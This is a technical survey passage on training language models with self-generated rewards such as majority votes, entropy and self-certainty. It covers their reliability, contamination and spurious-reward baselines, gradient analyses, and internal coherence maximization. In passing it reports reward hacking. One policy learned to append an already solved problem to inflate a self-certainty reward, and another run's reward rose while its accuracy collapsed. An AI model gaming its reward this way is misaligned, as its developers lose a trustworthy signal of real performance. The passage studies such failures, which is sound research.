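If each voter is right with probability $p = 0.6$, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five voters, 73% with nine, and about 98% with 101. With $p = 0.4$, the figures are 32%, 27% and 2%.

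Rollouts from one model are not independent voters in this sense, even though they are sampled separately. They come from the same weights and so share the same gaps and tendencies. If one rollout misreads a question, another is more likely to misread it too. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on five-eighths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which averages to 60%. Two rollouts for the same question are then both right 51% of the time, compared with 36% for independent voters. Voting can raise accuracy only to 62.5%, however many rollouts are used.

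A vote can therefore go wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because an unlucky sample favoured some other answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors for questions with two possible answers. If one rollout is correct with probability $\rho$, the probability that a vote of $m$ rollouts misses the model's most likely answer satisfies

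$$V_m \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.7$ and 64 rollouts, the bound is 0.6%. With $\rho = 0.6$, it is 28%, and bringing it below 1% takes 231 rollouts, although the bound is loose and fewer would be enough in practice. With $\rho = 0.4$ and 64 rollouts, the bound is again 28%, but it now applies to the chance that the vote is correct, because the most likely answer is wrong. The vote is therefore wrong at least 72% of the time, and more sampling makes it wrong more often.

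We can't tell from the rollouts which case applies, because a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a decisive right one. Wang and colleagues therefore address only the sampling error, with a method that makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, though the 24 appear to include two in which every method collapsed.

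### The first results

In 2025 several groups reported that such rewards could work nearly as well as rewards from answer keys. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a test's questions without the answers, then measured accuracy on the same test. They call this test-time reinforcement learning. For each question they took a vote among 64 rollouts, then used 32 of them for a GRPO update.

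Their best-known result concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, from 35.6% to 68.1% on the easier AMC competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. It fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, and DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been extensively trained in reasoning, improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

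Training on majority votes can take a model past the accuracy of the starting model's own vote. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on AMC, the average accuracy of its rollouts ended more than 20 points above that of the untrained model's vote. The votes also change as the policy improves. On MATH-500, the larger model's learning curve came close to that of training on the test questions with their true answers. Training also helped on AIME, even though the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of questions. The wrong answers were so scattered that 92% of rollouts still received the reward that the correct label would have given.

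Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty as the reward. They trained on the MATH training problems and evaluated on separate tests. They also ran a version that used majority votes for the reward. The table gives percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval tests predicting what a given program will output.

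| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, training with the vote as the reward worked as well as training with the answer key, and here the model had not trained on the test questions. Self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics but better on code. Zhao and colleagues attribute the code result to self-certainty rewarding the whole response instead of only the final answer. They computed self-certainty with the current policy as it trained. When they used a frozen copy of the starting model instead, the policy learned to raise its reward by appending an already solved problem to its response.

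Prabhudesai and colleagues used negative token entropy as the reward in their method, RENT, and mostly trained and tested on the same questions. Unlike the other two groups, they compared their reward with one that only checks whether the response puts its answer in the required format. Averaged over five tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 50.2% to 57.7% with the entropy reward and to 52.8% with the format reward, so learning the format could account for about a third of the gain. They also reran majority voting, which reached 55.9%, and self-certainty, which reached 55.5%. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, a test of 30 questions. On the other four tests, the two methods' averages are almost equal.

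### Weaker gains after instruction tuning

A base model often loses marks because it rambles, repeats itself or puts its answer in the wrong place. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following requests, corrects much of this before reinforcement learning starts. If self-generated rewards mainly fix these faults, they should help instruction-tuned models less than base models.

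Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on MATH with each of the three confidence rewards and tracking accuracy for 80 steps. With self-certainty, the base version of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 52.4% to 58.3% on MATH-500 in the first 20 steps, then fell to 45.4%. The instruction-tuned version declined from the start, from 63.6% to 62.1% after 20 steps and 49.6% after 80. On GSM8K it fell from 86.0% to 74.5%. The other two rewards did no better for this model, and both runs eventually collapsed.

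They also sorted the base model's MATH-500 responses by answer and format. Correct answers in the right format rose from 260 to 288 over the first 20 steps, but the total number of correct answers, in any format, went from 291 to 289. The early gain was almost entirely formatting. By step 40 the total had dropped to 261. (The paper gives 235, but its own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.)

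Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's entropy at the start of training. They made a series of intermediate models by averaging the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions. Those that started with an entropy of 0.49 or more gained from training on self-certainty, while those at 0.44 or less gained little or nothing. As training lowered entropy, words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became rarer. At first this stopped models from second-guessing correct answers until they ran out of space, but later it also stopped them from reconsidering wrong ones. The explanation fits the data, but with only one family of averaged models, it is hard to separate entropy from the other effects of instruction tuning.

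RENT's gains on instruction-tuned models seem to contradict this. The difference may come from the training questions, since Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained on the test questions, or from how long each team trained.

### Random rewards, remembered answers and low starting points

More fundamentally, the reward may not have caused the gains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with true answers and by 27.1 with majority-vote labels that the starting model had produced in advance. It also rose by 24.1 points when only answers matching labels known to be wrong were rewarded, and by 21.4 when a coin flip decided each reward.

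A coin-flip reward does not depend on the rollout, so every rollout's expected advantage is zero and the updates should roughly cancel. Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior that training might amplify, and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, though it could not run the code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, even with spurious rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to around 90% or higher.

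A 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the amplification to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% reaches its ceiling at 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, which it can never reach. The rule therefore restrains rare behaviour more than common behaviour. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward checks, cites evidence that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal, and treats the cause as unsettled. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random-reward training on strings of random tokens had sharply different results depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

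A model trained with random rewards is therefore a better baseline than the untrained model. Compared with that baseline, majority voting added 5.7 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment, and true answers added 7.7. Majority voting gave most of the benefit of true answers, but those 5.7 points were a small part of its total gain over the untrained model.

Memorization of test problems is another possible source of the gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problem exactly on LiveMathBench, a newer test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion rate was 42% on AMC and 20%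 on the 2024 AIME, but zero on the 2025 AIME.

This contamination is especially misleading for self-generated rewards. A model is likely to give a memorised answer often and confidently, so agreement is a better sign of correctness on a contaminated test than on new problems.

Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse. The researchers conclude that contamination explains the success of spurious rewards. They did not test ordinary majority voting or confidence rewards, so their results don't show how much of the gain from those methods comes from memorization.

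Low starting scores also inflate gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. Wu and colleagues found that removing the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, substantially raised the base Qwen models' scores. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought it up to that level.

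The same problem shows up across papers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 32.7% on MATH-500 in Zuo and colleagues' tests and at 53.2% in Zhang and colleagues'. That 20.5-point difference is about half the 40.3 points that TTRL added. In another of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model scored lower on the easiest of the five difficulty levels (25.9%) than on the middle one (36.3%), which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. On the easiest problems, training cut the average response from 2,339 tokens to 624, roughly as one would expect if the model had mainly learned to end its responses.

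### Other model families and newer tests

Instruction-tuned models offer a fairer test because their starting scores vary less between papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, started at 48.6% on MATH-500 in Zuo and colleagues' paper and at 49.6% in Prabhudesai and colleagues'. In 2026, Wang and colleagues reran the earlier methods on five such models. They trained on each test's questions for a fixed period and scored the final model, so a run that improved and then collapsed counts as a collapse. The table gives accuracy in percent.

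| Model | MATH-500: start | Vote | Entropy | AIME 2025: start | Vote | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.7 | 62.3 | 55.7 | 0.8 | collapsed | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5 | 70.9 | 56.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0 | 79.5 | collapsed | 6.1 | 17.4 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.2 | 77.9 | 64.8 | 8.0 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.3 | 57.4 | collapsed | 0.3 | collapsed | collapsed |

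Majority voting has the strongest support of these rewards. It improved all five models on MATH-500, by 5 to 17 points. Llama gained the most, and neither memorised problems nor a habit of writing Python is likely to explain its gain. Zuo and colleagues had reported almost the same improvement for this Llama model, from 43.9% to 61.6%. The main contrary evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, whose runs of TTRL worked on Qwen models but often gave no gain on Llama and OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It is unclear from the papers why the results differ. Shao and colleagues included base models and stopped after 100 steps, and either choice could have contributed.

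Entropy rewards are much less dependable. Prabhudesai and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500, but the same model collapsed in Wang and colleagues' run. The best result for this reward outside the Qwen family is Mistral-7B-Instruct's improvement from 38.1% to 49.2% on GSM8K, the one test for which Prabhudesai and colleagues used separate training questions. The format reward raised the model only to 39.3%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct barely improved on the same test, from 85.7% to 85.9%. Zhao and colleagues report that self-certainty also works on Llama and OLMo models, but Wang and colleagues did not rerun it.

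The 2025 AIME is a better test of new reasoning because its questions are too recent for these models to have memorised. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage on this exam, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wang and colleagues found larger gains from voting, but only for the two models that started above 5%. The exam has 30 questions, so the improvement from 6.1% to 17.4% means solving between three and four more problems. In the run in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapsed, the pseudo-labels were almost never correct, while the share of rollouts that agreed with them rose towards 100%.

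Voting also did little for GPQA, changing the five models' scores by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. The questions test specialised knowledge that a model may lack. They are also multiple-choice with four options, so wrong answers are limited to three options and cannot scatter as they do when the answer can be any number.

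## Why training on wrong majority answers can still help

When the policy's most common answer is wrong, the majority-vote reward reinforces it. On the 2024 AIME, the majority answer was initially wrong for 63% of the questions, yet Zuo and colleagues saw accuracy on the exam roughly triple. Some researchers follow a single prompt through training and conclude that voting only makes the model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often. Others look at the whole batch of prompts behind each update, where the effects of wrong labels can cancel out.

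### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

Zuo and colleagues begin their explanation with the fact that a wrong label does not make every reward wrong. A rollout with a wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever its answer differs from the label, even if the label is wrong too. They call this a "lucky hit".

Suppose the policy attempts the earlier counting problem, whose answer is 40, twelve times. Two rollouts reach 46, one reaches 40, and the other nine reach nine different wrong answers, so 46 wins the vote and becomes the label. The two rollouts that reached 46 and the one that reached 40 get the wrong reward, but the other nine correctly get 0. Reward accuracy on this prompt is therefore 75%, even though the label is wrong. In general, if the winning wrong answer has a share $w$ of the rollouts and the right answer has a share $c$, reward accuracy is $1-w-c$. It is high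 when the model's answers are scattered and few of them are right.

Reward accuracy on AIME was 92% despite a label accuracy of 37% because the starting model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

That 92% reward accuracy can't by itself explain why training helps. The model started with an accuracy of 12.9%, so a reward that was always 0 would have been right for about 87% of rollouts, and the model would have learned nothing from it. The few errors also have the most influence on training. In the example, GRPO gives each rollout that reached the wrong answer, 46, an advantage of +2.24, and gives every other rollout, including the correct one, −0.45. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that the positive advantage grows as the winning answer's share shrinks, and proposes giving positive reward only when one answer is clearly ahead.

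### Sharpening one prompt at a time

He and colleagues work out what voting does to a single prompt, using the closed-form solution for KL-regularised training. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. Responses with that answer have a reward of 1 and all others have 0, so the formula multiplies the probability of the first group by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the second group alone, and rescales:

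$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With $\beta = 1$ the factor is about 2.72. A majority answer that starts at 40% has odds of 0.67, which rise to 1.81, or a probability of 64%. A second full step, starting from the new policy, brings it to 83%, and a third to 93%. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If the right answer started at 30% and lost the vote, it would fall to 18% after one step and 8% after two. (A full step means solving the objective completely. A real update goes only part of the way.)

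The theorem by He and colleagues states that repeating this process drives $p$ to 1. The policy ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote, while different solutions that lead to that answer keep their relative probabilities. In the main text, the theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. Under these assumptions, $p$ keeps rising but need not converge to 1. For example, a probability that goes from 40% to 50%, 55%, and 57.5%, with each increase half the last, rises forever without passing 60%.

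The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, which is that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full-step solution. Under this assumption, $1-p$ shrinks by at least a constant factor each time, so $p$ does converge to 1. In the example, updates that cover a tenth of the distance would shrink $1-p$ by at least 4% per step. (One inequality in the proof overstates how fast this happens early in training, but a weaker bound based on the starting probability leads to the same conclusion.)

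The result also depends on what the KL penalty is tied to. In the calculation above, the penalty at each step measures distance from the latest policy. If it stays tied to the original policy, the best policy gives the majority answer 64% of the time, and further training does not raise that figure. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had earlier claimed, in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, that majority voting drives the favoured answer's probability to 1. Their objective includes a penalty tied to the initial policy, so the claim holds only if the penalty's weight is zero. Many training recipes drop the penalty or update the policy it is tied to, and the theorem is a reasonable guide for these.

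To check their assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. Their ordinary runs use only eight rollouts per prompt, so the majority answer can change by chance from one step to the next.

A larger test used 25 MATH-500 problems, again training on each one separately. The reward was sequence probability instead of a vote, and the researchers tracked Qwen3-1.7B-Base's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always chooses the most likely next token. For 22 problems, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its greedy answer was right. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct, although the greedy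 answer was wrong at first. Sharpening can therefore correct an answer when correct rollouts happen to get the highest reward, but this was rare.

### Effects between problems

A strictly prompt-by-prompt account leaves out how training on one problem affects others, and He and colleagues' own experiments show such an effect. They trained the same model on each of six problems for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. These two were not a random sample, because both had also improved when the model trained on them directly. The test shows that training on wrong answers can correct answers to other problems, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

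In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model by majority voting on 32 problems for which its most common answer was initially wrong and had more than 40% of 64 votes. After 100 steps, all the majority-vote labels were still wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. The researchers suggest that such a small training set changes the model only locally. That might explain why the training did little harm, but it does not explain why it helped on other problems. The experiment had no random-reward baseline, so the gain could reflect better formatting.

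Training on some problems can also reduce accuracy on others. In an extreme test, He and colleagues took one majority vote on each of 1,024 prompts, then made 1,024 updates with the same labels and rollouts. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. If training had only made the model more likely to give the answer it already favored on each problem, accuracy on those tests should have ended near that of the starting model's majority vote. Reusing old rollouts so heavily is unusual and may have caused some of the damage, but training on these prompts clearly changed the model's answers to other problems.

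### How errors cancel across a batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that it is better to analyze the whole batch than individual prompts. Each prompt contributes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction to move each of the model's weights. GRPO adds the gradients from the whole batch and makes one update to the weights, which all prompts share.

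For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a prompt's own gradient changed the model's output on that prompt less than twice as much as a step along another prompt's gradient. With at least 64 prompts in a batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. One wrong label therefore has little effect on its own prompt, and the outcome of training depends on how the errors from all the wrong labels add up.

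Suppose each prompt would move the model one unit north if its label were correct, but a quarter of the prompts have wrong labels, each of which adds an error of five units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of their number. A batch of 16 prompts then moves the model 16 units north, with an error of about 10 units, and a batch of 256 moves it 256 units north, with an error of about 40. If all the errors point east, they add up to 20 units in the smaller batch and 320 in the larger one, which is 1.25 times the movement north in both cases.

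Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the gold update, which uses the true answers for the same responses:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The shrinkage $\lambda$ is the fraction of the gold update missing from the vote's update. $E_\perp$ is the part of the vote's update perpendicular to the gold update, and the misdirection $R$ is its length divided by the gold update's length. If the gold update goes 10 units north and the vote's goes 9 north and 3 east, shrinkage is 10% and misdirection is 0.3. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes what the model learns.

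The cosine of the angle between the updates measures how well their directions agree. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. In this example it is $9/\sqrt{9^2+3^2}$, or about 0.95.

For a batch of $B$ prompts, of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ have wrong labels, the misdirection satisfies

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

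The typical sizes of the errors and the gold gradients are $s_e$ and $s_g$. The average alignment between the errors on different prompts is $\rho_e$, and $\rho_g$ is the same quantity for the gold gradients. If $\rho_e$ is zero and $\rho_g$ is positive, misdirection approaches zero as the batch grows, whatever the share of wrong labels $\varepsilon$. If $\rho_e$ is also positive, misdirection approaches $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is proportional to the share of wrong labels, and no batch size can reduce it below that limit.

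Random flips are the simplest example of reward errors that cancel out on average. If every reward has a 20% chance of being reversed, a correct rollout gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.6 instead of 1. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected update points in the same direction as the gold update and is 60% as long.

Measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base suggest that majority-vote errors on different prompts point in nearly unrelated directions. Gold gradients from different prompts had an average cosine of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors had average cosines of 0.0004 and 0.0002 in the same two cases, about the same as gradients from a random reward. Although 0.022 is small, it was enough for the shared part of the gold gradients to outweigh the part specific to each prompt once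 a batch had about 40 to 50 prompts. The training batches had 256.

### The comparison on five models

Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 256 to 1,536 math problems, depending on the model, and stored a compressed gradient for every response. A reward changes only the weight of each response's gradient, so they could compare different rewards on identical responses. They left out problems whose 16 responses were all right or all wrong, because these produce no gold update.

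The raw cosine between the vote's update and the gold update is hard to interpret, because even two gold updates from different prompts do not match closely. The researchers therefore split the prompts into random halves and measured three cosines across the halves: vote with gold ($X$), gold with gold ($Y$) and vote with vote ($Z$). The noise-corrected cosine is

$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

which estimates how well the two updates would agree if each were averaged over unlimited prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the three values were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, which gives 0.997. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

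| Model | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) | Vote with gold | Gold with gold | Problems compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) | 0.834 | 0.842 | 636 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) | 0.600 | 0.606 | 164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) | 0.818 | 0.799 | 151 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) | 0.360 | 0.371 | 247 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) | 0.399 | 0.438 | 208 |

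On every model, the vote's expected update pointed in the gold direction as far as the data could show, though the intervals for the Llama models are wide. This result does not require most of the labels to be right. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 164 problems, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the vote's update would still raise the expected gold reward on 82% of those 76, almost entirely because of the other prompts in the batch.

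This agreement is an average over many possible batches, but in the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, misdirection was 0.43. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers included the problems they had left out, many of which the model never solved. The vote rewards some answer even when no rollout is correct. The noise-corrected cosine hardly changed, at 0.985, so the extra errors seem to be mostly noise, though they are large for a single update.

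### Majority vote against a learned reward model

The paper's most direct comparison applies different rewards to the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses, before any training. The reward model is GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an existing model with 3 billion parameters. Intuitor rewards self-certainty, here corrected for response length. The table also includes gold labels with 20% of the rewards flipped, either at random or on the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

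| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Noise-corrected cosine with gold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 (0.989–1.006) |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 (0.974–0.991) |
| Intuitor, length-controlled | – | 0.969 (0.955–0.971) |
| Gold, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 (0.969–1.059) |
| Gold, flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 (0.249–0.323) |

The two flipped rewards are the clearest evidence for the batch account. Both contain the same share of errors, but random flips preserve the update's direction, while flips that follow a shared rule remove nearly all of its alignment with the gold direction. When 31% of rewards were flipped by length, the cosine with the gold direction was −0.129, so the update pointed slightly away from it.

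The reward model and Intuitor fall short for a similar reason, though by much less. A majority vote's errors differ from problem to problem, but a reward model may give higher scores to the same kind of response on every problem, and adding more problems does not average that bias out. The reward model's cosine of 0.982 means that the part of the expected update perpendicular to the gold direction is about 19% as large as the part along it. The ratio is about 25% for Intuitor and more than 300% for flips by length.

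Errors that align across problems do less harm when they are small or lie mostly along the gold direction. The reward model's errors were slightly more aligned than those of the length flips (0.054 against 0.043), yet its update stayed much closer to gold.

Results from one 3B reward model can show that a learned reward may contain errors that a larger batch will not remove, but not that reward models in general give worse updates than voting. The difference here is small, and the two intervals overlap slightly. Larger reward models may judge mathematics much better, and voting works best on mathematics problems with short answers. The experiment also can't separate the effects of human preferences from those of the model's size or training data. Wilson and colleagues did not train a policy with this reward model, so its effect on final accuracy is unknown.

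Intuitor's results varied more between models. Its length-controlled cosine was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. Both Llama models were instruction-tuned, so either the model family or the tuning could explain the difference. The low figures fit the earlier finding that confidence rewards help instruction-tuned models less.

Training experiments show more mixed effects from random errors. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%. In another study, wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. These labels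 resemble wrong majority answers, so the drop in accuracy is evidence against assuming that such errors always cancel out.

Part of the difference may be that the current policy's votes change as the model does. At step 20 of a training run, Wilson and colleagues replaced these votes with the starting model's. The starting model's votes were right almost as often (33% of prompts against 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current policy's votes.

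### Short runs, and a remaining gap

That run was one of two in which Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, once with gold labels and once with majority votes. Each step used 256 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, and neither run used a KL penalty. In the majority-vote run, misdirection fell from 0.43 to 0.24 by step 20.

The voting run also corrected some majority answers on problems outside its training set. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the starting model's vote was wrong on 66. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of these, or 20%, while random variation between samples would correct about 7%. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong. These corrections must have come from training on other problems, which is inconsistent with a strict sharpening account. Some may still reflect formatting, because a response without an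 extractable answer doesn't count in the vote. In the gold run, the program could extract an answer from only 67% of responses on the first step and 84% by step 8.

The runs lasted only 26 steps, too few to use any training problem twice. Errors from different steps were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured. The voting run's entropy rose sharply after step 15, a period the paper does not analyse. The training results come from a single Qwen model, and models in that family can improve even with random rewards.

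Errors that cancel early in training may stop cancelling later. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a majority-vote run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model in the reward comparison above. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem, and its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. Once every prompt pushes the model towards the same wrong answer, a larger batch no longer helps. Cancellation also helps only if some labels are correct and give training a useful direction. In the AIME 2025 run where Wang and colleagues found almost no correct labels, accuracy fell to zero.

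Even in the short runs, gold labels did better on problems outside the training set. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses started at 0.747. After 20 steps it was 0.772 with majority-vote training and 0.845 with gold labels. The accuracy of single responses rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with gold labels. Majority-vote training therefore gave about 90% of the gold labels' improvement in single responses, but only about a quarter of their improvement in the vote. This roughly fits the sharpening account, since most of the gain from majority-vote training came from making single responses agree with answers that already won the vote.

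If noise in individual updates caused the gap between majority-vote and gold-label training, larger batches should narrow it. Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch to 512 problems and compared the runs at step 10 on the hardest problems. Voting accuracy was 0.545 with majority-vote training and 0.582 with gold labels. The true difference could be zero, but there was no clear sign that the gap had closed. They conclude that the gap must come from something their measure of misdirection does not capture.

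## Replacing human labels with the model's own coherent judgements

Majority votes and confidence scores can replace the reward model, but another approach keeps it and changes only the source of its labels. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model works the same way whether a person or a program chose the labels, so developers can train two reward models on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with program-chosen labels, and attribute any difference between them to the labels. This comparison is cleaner than the earlier one between majority votes and a 3B reward model.

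*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method that most of this work builds on. ICM uses a base model to find the set of labels that fits together best.

### How the search chooses labels

ICM starts with a collection of claims, each to be labelled "true" or "false". A claim might be that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B, for preference data, or that a given solution is correct, for mathematics. Two quantities determine how good a labelled set $D$ is.

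One is mutual predictability. Hide the label of one claim, put all the other claims and their labels in the prompt as examples, and record the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Doing this for every claim and adding the logarithms gives

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises. The other quantity, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both having the label "true". The overall score is

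$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 50.

A thousand claims have $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, so ICM can't try them all. It uses a version of simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad steps early on to avoid getting stuck. The search begins with random labels on a few claims, typically eight. In each round, it picks a claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others. If this creates a contradiction, the algorithm tries every consistent combination of labels for the two claims involved and keeps the best. It then calculates the change in the score, $\Delta$. An improvement always stays. A change for the worse stays with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls with the round number $n$:

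$$T = \max\!\Big(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1+0.99\ln n}\Big).$$

Log-probabilities are never positive, so under the published formula a new claim lowers the score unless its label makes the other labels easier to predict. If nothing else changes, a label with a probability of 90% lowers the score by about 5.3 points. ICM keeps such a label 59% of the time in the first round, when $T$ is 10, but less than 2% of the time in round 1,000, when $T$ is about 1.3. Later labels therefore have to make the others easier to predict to have much chance of being kept. When the search rejected too many labels, Wen and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ to 20 or 30.

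### Four statements

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests (cheating the tests that check a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each.

These four claims can be labelled true or false in 16 ways. Exactly one claim in each opposing pair should be true, which leaves four labellings. Two are mixed, with one favouring honesty and hacking and the other favouring lying and correct code. A model could not easily predict one half of a mixed labelling from the other half. The remaining two follow a clear pattern, with the first favouring honesty and correct code and the second favouring lying and hacking. The first is more probable than the second only because of what the model learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining.

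The table adds invented probabilities, using the same probability for all four labels in a row.

| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label | $\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)$ | $\mathcal{I}(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

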